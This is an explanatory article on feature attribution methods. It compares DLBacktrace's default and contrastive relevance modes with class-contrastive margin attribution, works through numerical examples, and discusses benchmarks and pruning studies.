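# Default and contrastive modes in feature attribution, and their use near classification boundaries

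## What do "default" and "contrastive" mean in feature attribution?

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, the feature's share of that output. The features may be pixels, words or the entries on a loan application. Engineers use the numbers to check what a model relies on and to explain individual decisions. A default attribution explains one score, with one number per feature and no comparison with another class. People in the field use "contrastive" for two different alternatives. One, sign-separated attribution, keeps the contributions that support a result apart from those that oppose it. The other, class-contrastive attribution, explains why the model chose one class over another.

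### From features to a decision

A small classifier might sort help-desk messages into billing, technical and sales. Its features are the counts of three words: "invoice", "error" and "account". For each class, the classifier multiplies every count by a weight and adds the products to get the class's raw score, or logit. (Most classifiers also add a constant, the bias, which is zero here.) The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Classifiers with a single yes-or-no logit use the sigmoid function instead.

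Suppose a message contains "invoice" once, "error" once and "account" twice. The contributions to each logit are as follows.

| Word | Count | Billing | Technical | Sales | Billing minus technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "invoice" | 1 | +2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| "error" | 1 | −1.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| "account" | 2 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Softmax gives billing a probability of about 60%, technical 37% and sales 3%, so the classifier selects billing. Billing is the target class, the one whose score or selection we want to explain. If we ask why the message did not go to the technical team, technical is the contrast class. The margin is the target's logit minus the contrast class's logit, which is 0.5 here.

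The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, and the decision changes there if no third class scores higher. A message with "invoice" five times and "error" six times lies on the boundary between billing and technical. The message in the table is a borderline case, an input with a small margin. One more "error" would bring the margin to −2.0 and send the message to the technical team.

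All these contributions are measured from a reference point, which is itself an input. The table uses an empty message. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, lists other common choices, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of an image. The choice changes the contributions. If the reference point is a message that contains "account" twice and neither of the other words, "account" contributes nothing to the billing logit, compared with +3.0 from the empty message. In both cases the contributions add up to the score of the input minus the score of the reference point (4.0 from the empty message, 1.0 from the other), a property called completeness.

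### How the methods divide a score

For a linear classifier the division is easy, since each feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the reference point. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that several well-known methods reduce to weight times value on a linear model with a reference point of zero. The methods give different results on neural networks, which are not linear.

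Gradient methods start from the slope of the score, which is how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. The simplest, gradient×input, multiplies the slope by the feature's value. This gives the wrong total when the slope varies. For a score of $x^2$ and an input of 3, the slope is 6 and the product is 18, twice the actual score of 9. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along a straight line from the reference point to the input, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. With a reference point of 0, the average slope is 3, so the attribution is 9, as completeness requires. The two methods are still closely related. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), on a smooth model, any attribution that satisfies completeness and two other common axioms equals gradient×input plus a remainder, which is zero when the model is linear.

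Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among players. In feature attribution, the features are the players, and a value function gives the model's score when only some of them are present. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the score, and averages over every possible order. Suppose a score is 1 when a message contains both "refund" and "overdue", and 0 otherwise. Whichever word is added second contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 0.5. It is harder to decide how to score a message with missing features. One can fill the gaps with reference values, or average over the values that are likely given the features present. As Sarpong and Commey point out, these two approaches agree only when the features are statistically independent.

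Relevance propagation starts with the score at the output and works backwards through the network to the input. "Relevance" is this family's word for attribution. At each layer, a unit's relevance is divided among the units in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. For example, a unit that has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) traces the best-known version, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), to the conservation property that total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. This property is the counterpart of completeness. According to *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023), basic LRP gives the same numbers as gradient×input in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.

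The methods can disagree a good deal in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Choosing between "default" and "contrastive" therefore determines only part of what an attribution means.

### Keeping support and opposition apart

*DLBacktrace* (Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that uses a relevance-propagation method to explain neural networks. The library's default mode gives each unit of the network a single relevance score, while its contrastive mode gives each unit two, one for the contributions that support the output and one for those that detract from it.

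Separate positive and negative scores can hold more information than one signed score, because a feature may affect the output through several routes. If "account" added 4 to the billing logit through one hidden unit and subtracted 1 through another, a signed attribution would show +3, while a fully sign-separated one would show 4 in favour and 1 against.

AryaXAI, the company behind the library, also documents a framework called Arya-xAI, which uses the same propagation steps. The developers label default mode "network analysis". It sends a single positive value back through the network, and engineers can use the results to prune units that contribute little or to modify saturated ones. They label contrastive mode "decision analysis", in which positive and negative values show which features push the decision up or down. In default mode, some relevance is lost to the bias terms during propagation,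 whereas the contrastive calculation ignores those terms.

None of this involves a second class. In the developers' demonstration on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Arya-xAI marks "positive contrast" in green and "negative contrast" in blue, and the user does not pick another digit for comparison. A blue pixel counts against the output being explained, but not necessarily in favour of any particular alternative. In the help-desk classifier, for example, "error" lowers the billing and sales logits by 1.0 each, so it does not help explain a choice between those two.

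### Asking why one class and not another

The class-against-class meaning is older and comes from the philosophy of explanation. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) belongs to a tradition that explains an event by giving its causes. But an event has many causes, and most of them would make a poor answer. Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that which cause explains the event depends on the comparison the questioner has in mind. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year and not in other years, but not why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not. India's failure to store food might explain that difference.

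Lipton holds that explaining why one event happened rather than another requires citing a cause of the event that has no counterpart on the side of the alternative. He rejects two other accounts. One is to explain the event by itself and then add that, since it happened, the alternative could not. On that account, any explanation of why Johnson beat Christie in a race would also explain why he beat Williams, which it may not. The other, proposed by David Lewis, is to cite a cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton replies that if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

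Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this literature to computer scientists in a review of more than 250 publications. He argues that people ask "Why P rather than Q?" even when they leave Q unspoken. Following Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil. The fact corresponds to the target class and the foil to the contrast class. In his example, a program identifies arthropods, and an explanation of why it labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle can cite the eight legs and leave out the eyes and wings. Lipton had shown that a full answer to "Why a spider rather than not a spider?" amounts to listing all the causes, which is a reason not to read a bare "Why a spider?" that way.

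Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation has a foil. Miller himself reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea for plain questions of fact, which they think people ask out of curiosity rather than surprise. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes philosophers on both sides, and the view that the dispute is only about words. So a default attribution can answer a different question, what made this score as high as it is, and is not defective merely because it lacks a contrast class.

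Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied the fact and the foil to neural classifiers. The last layer of such a classifier is usually linear. It multiplies an internal representation of the input, $\mathbf{h}$, by one row of weights per class to get the logits. Subtracting the foil's row from the fact's row gives a direction, $\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{fact}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{foil}}$. The product $\mathbf{u}^T\mathbf{h}$ is the margin, and the model favours the fact over the foil exactly when it is positive. The margin doesn't depend on the weights of other classes or on anything in the representation that raises both logits equally. The paper's example is the biography of a dentist who specialises in oral surgery and works at a medical centre. The medical centre plausibly helps to explain why the model chose dentist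 over accountant, but hardly why it chose dentist over surgeon.

Margin attribution fits Lipton's account well but not exactly. His account works best with two actual cases to compare, such as two patients or two countries, whereas a classifier has one input and two scores. He also left open how an explanation should handle differences that favor opposite outcomes. In a margin attribution, they can at least be added. In the help-desk message, "invoice" contributes +3.0 and "error" contributes −2.5, which leaves the 0.5 by which billing won.

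The label "contrastive" can refer to different calculations, even within relevance propagation. The Python package autolrp offers a "contrastive attribution" that isolates what is distinctive to each of two classes in one image, which DLBacktrace's contrastive mode does not do. In logic-based explanation, a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values must be free to change for the prediction to change, as in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026). Contrastive learning is unrelated to these uses. It is a training method whose supervised form, examined in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi et al., 2026), pulls examples of the same class together and pushes the others away.

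### Two independent choices

Anyone computing an attribution has to choose whether to explain a single score or a margin, and whether to keep the signs. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) apply integrated gradients to the margin between two image classes. Their features are visual "concepts", which are recurring patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network's internal activations. To summarise many images, they average either the signed attributions or their absolute values. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, one of the concepts extracted for beagles had a strongly negative value, so for this pair it favours the foxhound.

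| | Magnitudes only | Signed contributions |
|---|---|---|
| **One class's score** | "invoice" 2, "error" 1, "account" 3. In use: DLBacktrace's default mode, as the Arya-xAI developers describe it | "invoice" +2, "error" −1, "account" +3. In use: DLBacktrace's contrastive mode, which reports the two signs separately |
| **Margin between two classes** | "invoice" 3, "error" 2.5, "account" 0. In use: the mean absolute importance of Visser and colleagues | "invoice" +3, "error" −2.5, "account" 0. In use: the mean signed importance of Visser and colleagues |

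DLBacktrace's two modes are both in the top row because they explain the same score, but only one keeps the signs. A user can also move down a column, explaining a margin instead of a score, and still discard the signs. Neither choice requires special software. The experiments in *Feature salience* (2026), for instance, take ordinary attributions of a model with a single output and average their absolute values over an image's colour channels.

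The rows merge for a yes-or-no classifier with one logit. It predicts yes when the logit is above a threshold, usually zero, so the logit is already a margin, and evidence against yes is evidence for no. This does not hold with three or more classes.

With gradient methods and Shapley values, attributing the margin directly gives the same result as attributing each logit and subtracting, if the signs are kept. Taking absolute values before subtracting changes the result. The word "error" contributes −1.0 to billing and +1.5 to technical, a difference of 2.5 in favour of technical. Subtracting the magnitudes leaves only 0.5, which makes the main evidence against billing look minor.

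## How do DLBacktrace's default and contrastive modes calculate relevance?

According to the Arya-xAI documentation, DLBacktrace starts the same way in both modes. It turns the network into a graph, with the outputs as roots and the inputs as leaves, then works through the graph level by level until every input has a relevance. The modes differ in how they divide relevance inside each unit, so a single unit shows most of the difference.

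Like the help-desk classifier, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, $b$, but it then passes the total through an activation function such as ReLU. Sankarapu and colleagues add up the positive weighted inputs to get $X_p$ and the negative ones to get $X_n$.

Suppose four inputs contribute +4, +1, −3 and −1.5, and the bias is zero. Then $X_p$ is 5, $X_n$ is −4.5 and the total is 0.5. The unit's output has a relevance of 1, which the algorithm must divide among the four inputs.

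### Default mode

In the November 2024 text of the DLBacktrace paper, default mode adds up the sizes of all the contributions, whatever their signs:

$$T = X_p + |X_n| + |b|$$

The positive inputs together receive $X_p/T$ of the unit's relevance, the negative inputs $|X_n|/T$, and the bias $|b|/T$. Within each group, an input's share is proportional to the size of its contribution. Here $T$ is 9.5, so the four inputs receive 0.42, 0.11, 0.32 and 0.16.

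All four relevance values are positive, even though two of the inputs, which together hold 47% of the relevance, lowered the total. The third input has a relevance of 0.32, but removing it would raise the unit's total from 0.5 to 3.5. Default relevance measures how much an input affected the total, but not whether it raised or lowered it.

DLBacktrace switches off contributions where the activation function is saturated, instead of giving them their usual shares. A function is saturated where it is flat or nearly flat, so that a small change in the total makes little or no difference to the output. ReLU is flat below zero, and the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. The unit in the example is unaffected if it uses ReLU, because its total is above zero.

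A bias reduces the relevance that reaches the inputs. If the example had a bias of +0.5, $T$ would be 10 and the inputs would receive 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.15. The remaining 0.05 would go to the bias and would not be propagated further. These losses add up over many layers, and the DLBacktrace paper suggests using the ratio of bias to input as a diagnostic for each layer.

DLBacktrace divides relevance in proportion to weight times input, so an input of zero always receives none. In effect, the method uses zero as its reference point, although Sankarapu and colleagues say it needs no reference point and count this as an advantage, since a suitable one is hard to construct when the data have many dimensions. For example, if an engineer has rescaled income so that the average is zero, an applicant with an average income will get no relevance for income, however heavily the model relies on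 it.

### Two versions of the default formula

The February 2025 text of the paper drops the absolute values from the denominator, which becomes $X_p + X_n + b$. Read literally, the new formula divides by 0.5 instead of 9.5, so the inputs receive 8, 2, 6 and 3, a total of 19 from a starting relevance of 1.

The problem arises when large contributions nearly cancel, because the formula then divides by a small total. If the last contribution changes from −1.5 to −1.9, the total falls to 0.1 and the four inputs receive 40, 10, 30 and 19. At −2.1 the total is −0.1 and they receive −40, −10, −30 and −21, so a slight change in one contribution reverses every sign. The November formula gives the first input about 0.40 in both cases. These errors also multiply from layer to layer. Even with the original −1.5, a starting relevance of 1 would become 361 if the units one layer down cancelled to the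 same degree.

The February text may use $X_n$ for the size of the negative sum, in which case the two formulas agree whenever the bias is zero. The documentation also supports the November rule. It gives a single positive value that shrinks only because of the bias, which does not fit the literal February formula because that formula can create relevance or make it negative.

The package descriptions do not give the formula, but a user can find out which rule an installed release applies by explaining a single linear unit with the four contributions above and no bias. Sankarapu and colleagues set the starting relevance to 100 by default in a later release. With that setting, the November rule would return values that total 100, while the literal February rule's would total 1,900.

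### Contrastive mode

Contrastive mode gives every unit both a supporting and an opposing relevance value, so it propagates both back through the network. At each unit, the algorithm must determine which inputs receive the supporting relevance and which receive the opposing relevance.

To decide where each stream goes, the algorithm checks the sign of the unit's total, $X_p + X_n + b$, and compares the unit's two relevance values. The paper calls the result the relevance polarity. The sign of a contribution isn't enough on its own because a unit's output can count against a class. For example, if a unit detects fur and its output counts against the class "frog", an input that raises the output opposes "frog", and an input that lowers it supports "frog".

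| Unit's total | Larger relevance value | Positive contributions inherit | Negative contributions inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Supporting | Support | Opposition |
| Positive | Opposing | Opposition | Support |
| Negative | Supporting | Opposition | Support |
| Negative | Opposing | Support | Opposition |

In every row, the larger value goes to the contributions that have the same sign as the total. The algorithm then divides each value among the inputs that made those contributions, in proportion to the size of each contribution. A unit that feeds several later ones adds up the values it receives in each stream, so it can end up with both support and opposition.

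The paper leaves it unclear whether $X_n$ is a negative number or a magnitude. This section treats it as negative because the polarity rule only makes sense that way. If $X_n$ were a magnitude, the total could be negative only with a large negative bias, so the lower half of the table would hardly ever apply.

The relevance the example unit passes back depends on the two values it starts with. Suppose its output has a supporting relevance of 1 and an opposing relevance of 0. Because the total is positive and support is larger, the positive contributions receive the supporting relevance, split into 0.8 and 0.2. The negative contributions receive the opposing relevance, which is zero, even though they cancelled 90% of the positive sum. Opposing relevance also stays at zero further down, because the rule only divides what is already there.

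If the output values are 1 and 0.5, the positive contributions still receive 0.8 and 0.2 in the supporting stream, but the negative ones now receive 0.33 and 0.17 in the opposing stream. The opposing total of 0.5 comes entirely from the starting value, so negative contributions ten times weaker, −0.3 and −0.15, would have given the same result. A user can therefore compare inputs within one stream, but cannot tell from the two totals how strong the opposition was.

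The starting values are therefore important, but the documentation gives few details about them. In an early release, Sankarapu and colleagues describe one setting for the total relevance at the last layer, with a preferred value of 1. The later release has a similar setting. Neither release has a setting for a contrast class, and neither description explains how contrastive mode gets two values from one number. The key to the pictures in Arya-xAI's *MNIST DATA (INPUT)* includes a colour for negative contrast, so the software presumably puts something into the opposing stream. A user can also check this with the single-unit test by seeing whether the inputs with contributions of −3 and −1.5 receive any opposition.

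The documentation indicates that bias receives no relevance in this mode. However, the total in the polarity rule still includes it. Suppose the example unit is a logit, which can be negative, and has a bias of −1, so its total is now −0.5. With starting values of 1 and 0, all the support moves to the negative contributions, which receive 0.67 and 0.33, and none goes to the positive ones. If the software also left the bias out of the total, the positive contributions would still receive 0.8 and 0.2.

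The reversal can be reasonable. If a negative logit means "no", the inputs that lowered it support that decision. But the reversal happens all at once when the total crosses zero, which matters when comparing two similar cases on either side of a threshold.

### How other rules treat the same unit

The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the four inputs +8, +2, −6 and −3, which add up to 1 as they should. These are the numbers from the literal February formula with their signs restored. The individual values are still unstable when the total is close to zero.

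LRP's alpha-beta rule avoids this by handling the two signs separately. If $z_i$ is the contribution of input $i$, and $R$ is the unit's relevance, then

$$R_i = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_i^+}{\sum_k z_k^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_i^-}{\sum_k z_k^-}\right)R, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Here $z_i^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_i^-$ is the same for negative contributions. The user chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which must differ by one to keep the total relevance constant. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule excludes negative contributions, and the example unit passes back 0.8 and 0.2. DLBacktrace's contrastive mode gives the same result from starting values of 1 and 0.

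| Rule | Input with +4 | Input with +1 | Input with −3 | Input with −1.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLBacktrace default, November 2024 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1 |
| DLBacktrace default, February 2025, read literally | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 19 |
| DLBacktrace contrastive from (1, 0) | 0.8 support | 0.2 support | 0 | 0 | 1 support, 0 opposition |
| DLBacktrace contrastive from (1, 0.5) | 0.8 support | 0.2 support | 0.33 opposition | 0.17 opposition | 1 support, 0.5 opposition |
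| Basic LRP | +8 | +2 | −6 | −3 | 1 |
| LRP alpha-beta with α = 2, β = 1 | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 1 |

(The shares in the top row add up to 1 before rounding.)

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, opposing inputs do receive negative relevance, but $\beta$ fixes its total, so making the opposition ten times weaker would again change nothing. Both the alpha-beta rule and contrastive mode divide each group of contributions by that group's own sum, which prevents the explosion near zero but discards the balance between the groups. However, the alpha-beta rule adds everything into one signed number, while DLBacktrace keeps support and opposition separate all the way to the input.

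Another approach splits the network itself into two streams before assigning any relevance. For a ReLU unit whose inputs are zero or above, let $p$ be the sum of the positive contributions and $n$ the size of the negative sum. The unit's output is

$$\max(p - n, 0) = \max(p, n) - n.$$

Both terms on the right are monotone, so neither falls when an input rises. In the example they are 5 and 4.5, and their difference is the unit's output of 0.5. The next layer can use the same split, with negative weights moving values from one stream to the other. The amount of opposition then comes from the network's own calculation. Opposition ten times weaker would give a negative stream of 0.45, which neither contrastive mode nor the alpha-beta rule would show. The drawback is that both streams can grow much larger than their difference over successive layers.

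### What the benchmarks measured

Sankarapu and colleagues, who all worked for AryaXAI, compared DLBacktrace with other attribution methods on tables, images and text. AryaXAI describes the algorithm as patent-pending, so these are a vendor's tests of its own product. The results do not include a separate score for contrastive mode, which appears only in figures for two image-segmentation models, one for road scenes and one for colonoscopy, next to default mode and another method, Grad-CAM.

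The test on tabular data used 1,024 loans from the Lending Club dataset and a small neural network with an accuracy of 0.89. It compared DLBacktrace with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model around each case. On the MPRT measure, where lower is better, DLBacktrace averaged 0.562, SHAP 0.684 and LIME 0.933.

The meaning of that result is uncertain. The paper expands MPRT as "Maximal Perturbation Robustness Test" and treats it as a measure of stability. Elsewhere, MPRT stands for the model parameter randomisation test, which scrambles the network's weights and checks that the explanation changes. The paper reports a score for each of the network's four layers, which fits the randomisation test better. If the scores come from that test, DLBacktrace's low score shows that its explanations depend on what the model has learned, which is desirable but is not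 robustness. A second measure tracks how widely an explanation spreads its relevance. SHAP's explanations were the most concentrated, at 1.234, compared with 2.201 for DLBacktrace and 2.57 for LIME.

The image test used 500 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-34 network. DLBacktrace did best on all three measures:

- Faithfulness correlation compares the relevance of pixels with the change in the output after the pixels are altered. DLBacktrace scored 0.199 and the other four methods between 0.009 and 0.018.
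- Pixel flipping measures how the prediction holds up as the most relevant pixels change, and lower is better. DLBacktrace scored 0.199 and the others 0.249 to 0.253.
- Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation after a slight change to the image. DLBacktrace scored 0.617 and the others 154 to 1,070.

The gap in faithfulness is large, although 0.199 is still a weak correlation. The sensitivity scores are harder to trust. Every competing method produced infinite values in some batches, which suggests a numerical problem in the test, and Sankarapu and colleagues left those values out of the averages. The network's accuracy was also only 75.85%, on a dataset where networks of this type commonly exceed 90%, and the paper observes that weaker models tend to have less stable explanations.

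DLBacktrace did less well on text. The paper tested it on a BERT language model with an F1 score of 0.926, using SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The test replaced words with a placeholder, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the model's confidence as words were replaced. If an explanation is good, confidence should fall quickly when the most relevant words are replaced first and slowly when the least relevant are, so the difference between the two scores should be large.

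| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −6.7 | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 14.6 | 38.3 | 23.7 |
| Attention rollout | 16.1 | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| DLBacktrace | 15.4 | 30.7 | 15.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 20.0 | 21.7 | 1.8 |
| Random order | 25.1 | 25.7 | 0.6 |
| Gradient×input | 27.8 | 19.3 | −8.4 |

DLBacktrace comes fourth of seven on the difference, clearly better than a random order but far behind integrated gradients. If the test used default mode, this may be partly because default relevance has no signs. A word that strongly opposes the prediction gets a high default relevance, so the test would remove it early, and the model's confidence would rise instead of falling. Contrastive mode could avoid that by ranking words on support alone. Running the same test in both modes would be an easy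 way to check.

These results also predate much of the current software. The main branch of Sankarapu and colleagues' repository, now under the name Lexsi Labs, is a second version that was still changing in January 2026. The published comparison between the versions covers speed. On a Llama model with three billion parameters, an explanation that took 250 to 30,000 seconds now takes 12 to 18. The developers also list critical fixes for transformer models, which include BERT, so the SST-2 scores may no longer reflect what a user would get.

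### Pruning medical image models

The loss of signs in default mode matters less when the goal is to find parts of a network that don't affect the output, because deleting a unit with a large negative contribution would still change the output. Default mode is therefore a reasonable choice for pruning, its suggested use in the Arya-xAI documentation.

In *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025) trained VGG19, ResNet50 and a vision transformer on four medical datasets, including X-rays, endoscopy images and fetal ultrasound scans, and used relevance scores to prune them. For each network, they calculated the relevance of every neuron with DLBacktrace, LRP or integrated gradients, using ten training images per class. They chose the images at random, by the model's confidence, or from clusters of similar images. They then set the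 weights of the lowest-scoring neurons to zero and measured accuracy again.

The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, across all datasets and networks. Each range covers the three ways of choosing images.

| Method | 15% of neurons pruned | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | −0.1 to 0.0 | 1.6 to 2.7 | 19.6 to 20.5 | 38.2 to 39.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0 to 0.2 | 2.6 to 3.9 | 22.4 to 25.5 | 37.5 to 39.8 |
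| DLBacktrace | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5.4 to 5.9 | 21.5 to 23.9 | 38.4 to 40.0 |

Malik and colleagues rank DLBacktrace second, behind LRP. But it lost the most accuracy of the three methods at 30%, the level where the choice of method makes the most practical difference. At 15% all the methods lose almost no accuracy, and at 50% they all lose about a fifth of it or more. DLBacktrace does slightly better than integrated gradients at 50% with two of the three ways of choosing images. The variation between datasets and networks is much larger than these gaps, with a standard deviation of about 11 points for DLBacktrace at 30%.

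The vision transformers did far better than the averages, keeping their performance beyond 65% to 80% pruning, while the ResNets were stable only up to about 30% in most settings. The paper's claim of 40% to 50% pruning without loss therefore holds for some networks but not for the group as a whole.

Malik and colleagues do not compare their pruning results with simple alternatives, such as removing the neurons with the smallest weights, so it is unclear whether relevance scores helped. They also do not state which mode they used, which could affect the outcome. Accuracy sometimes rose slightly after pruning, and they suggest that the removed neurons had been misleading the model. Default mode would tend to protect such neurons because it gives high scores to strong opposition. If neurons were ranked by signed relevance, these would fall near the bottom and be removed early. Like the DLBacktrace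 paper, the study comes from AryaXAI, a connection that Malik and colleagues disclose.

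## What does an explanation of a single class score leave out?

Both of DLBacktrace's modes explain one class's score. But a classifier with several classes selects the class with the highest logit, so its choice depends on how the scores compare. An explanation of the billing logit alone can't show whether a word raised that logit more than it raised the technical logit.

### Softmax depends only on differences

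For logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$, softmax gives the target class $t$ the probability

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{s \neq t} e^{-(z_t - z_s)}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{z_t}$ gives the second, which contains only margins. If every logit rises by the same amount $c$, the top and bottom of the first fraction are both multiplied by $e^c$, which cancels. The help-desk classifier gives billing a probability of 60% with logits of 4.0, 3.5 and 1.0, and the probability would be the same with logits of 104.0, 103.5 and 101.0.

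*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks this property numerically with a random ten-class output layer and 1,000 hidden states. Across 100 versions of the layer, each combining a common logit shift with a change of coordinates, no probability changed by more than $3.43 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

The shift can also vary between inputs, as long as it is the same for every class. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use this to test explanations for linear classifiers. Suppose a feature has value $x_i$ and we add $\delta$ to its weight for every class. Every logit changes by $\delta x_i$, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the feature's default attribution changes from $w_i^t x_i$ to $(w_i^t + \delta)x_i$. Since $\delta$ can be any number, so can the attribution, unless $x_i$ is zero. An attribution of the margin stays the same because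 $\delta$ appears once for each class and cancels.

Suppose an engineer subtracts 2 from the weight of "invoice" for all three help-desk classes. The logits become 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, and the probabilities are still 60%, 37% and 3%. The default attribution to "invoice" for billing falls from +2.0 to 0. Yet in both versions, the message would go to the technical team if it didn't contain that word. The margin attribution to "invoice" is +3.0 in both.

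Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same arbitrary function $g(\mathbf{x})$ to all the logits of any softmax network leaves every prediction unchanged. But it adds the slope of $g$ to the slope of each logit, so an engineer could choose $g$ to make a logit's slopes highlight any part of an image.

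Integrated gradients has the same problem, although it satisfies an axiom that seems to rule it out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs receive the same attributions. The two help-desk classifiers meet this condition if the outputs are their probabilities, which are identical, but not if the outputs are their logits, which differ. Integrated gradients therefore gives different results for the two billing logits.

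This could matter in practice even though engineers don't normally add constants to the weights of a trained classifier. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue that two training runs could by themselves produce models that give the same probabilities but different logits. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the part that the logits have in common.

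This can happen in the last layer. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These slopes add up to zero across the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the classes' weights in that layer at its random starting value. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights, pulls this arbitrary average towards zero, so it may be small in many real networks. Lerma and Lucas show that it can distort an explanation, but they don't measure how often it does.

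### When two classes share a feature

A default attribution can mislead even if the logits contain nothing arbitrary, because one feature may support several classes. Suppose an image classifier has to choose between two similar animals, A and B, and three features contribute to their logits.

| Feature | Class A | Class B | Margin (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Stripes | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
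| Background | 2.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |

The classifier selects A with a probability of about 55%. In the default attribution for A, body shape ranks first, contributing 5.0 of A's score of 8.0, and stripes rank last. But body shape contributes almost as much to B, so it ranks last in the margin between A and B, where stripes and background have the largest values. Without the stripes, the classifier would select B, with a score of 8.3 to A's 7.0.

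The background's contribution also changes sign when A is compared with B. It adds 2.0 to A's logit but 3.5 to B's, so it favours B. Without it, A's lead would grow from 0.2 to 1.7. Separating the positive and negative contributions to A's logit would not reveal this, because all three are positive and the background would still be listed as support for A.

Explanations of real networks can overlap just as heavily. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied LRP to a picture of a zebra and an elephant. The maps for the two classes were the same, and each showed both animals. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found that a bird species classifier's default maps for the two most likely species differed mostly in intensity.

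### One logit or two

A classifier with only two classes can have either one output or two, and the choice affects what a default attribution means. With one logit $z$, the sigmoid gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. With two logits, softmax gives the first class

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}.$$

In the two-logit version, the margin $z_1 - z_2$ replaces $z$, so a user has to subtract one logit from the other to get what the single logit already provides.

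Wang and Wang also prove that, for linear models, the two designs are equivalent under gradient descent on the same data. Each training example changes the two-logit model's two sets of weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the difference between them changes as the single-logit model's weights would, but twice as fast for the same learning rate.

Suppose income contributes +1.2 to the single logit of a model that approves or declines loans. In an equivalent two-logit model, income might contribute +3.0 to "approve" and +1.8 to "decline", or −0.5 and −1.7. The difference is +1.2 for both pairs, but with the second pair, a default attribution of the "approve" logit would make income look like a reason against approval.

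### When subtracting two default attributions is enough

Subtracting one default attribution from another gives a class-contrastive attribution if the method is linear, which means that the attribution of a sum or difference of two scores is the sum or difference of their attributions. Write the margin between classes $t$ and $s$ as $m(\mathbf{x}) = z_t(\mathbf{x}) - z_s(\mathbf{x})$. For gradients, the result follows from the rule for differentiating a difference:

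$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $x_i$ gives the same result for gradient×input. For integrated gradients with reference point $\mathbf{x}'$, the same rule applies inside the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(m) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \mathrm{IG}_i(z_t) - \mathrm{IG}_i(z_s).$$

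Sundararajan and colleagues include linearity among the axioms they use to characterise methods of this kind. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists it among the axioms common in the literature.

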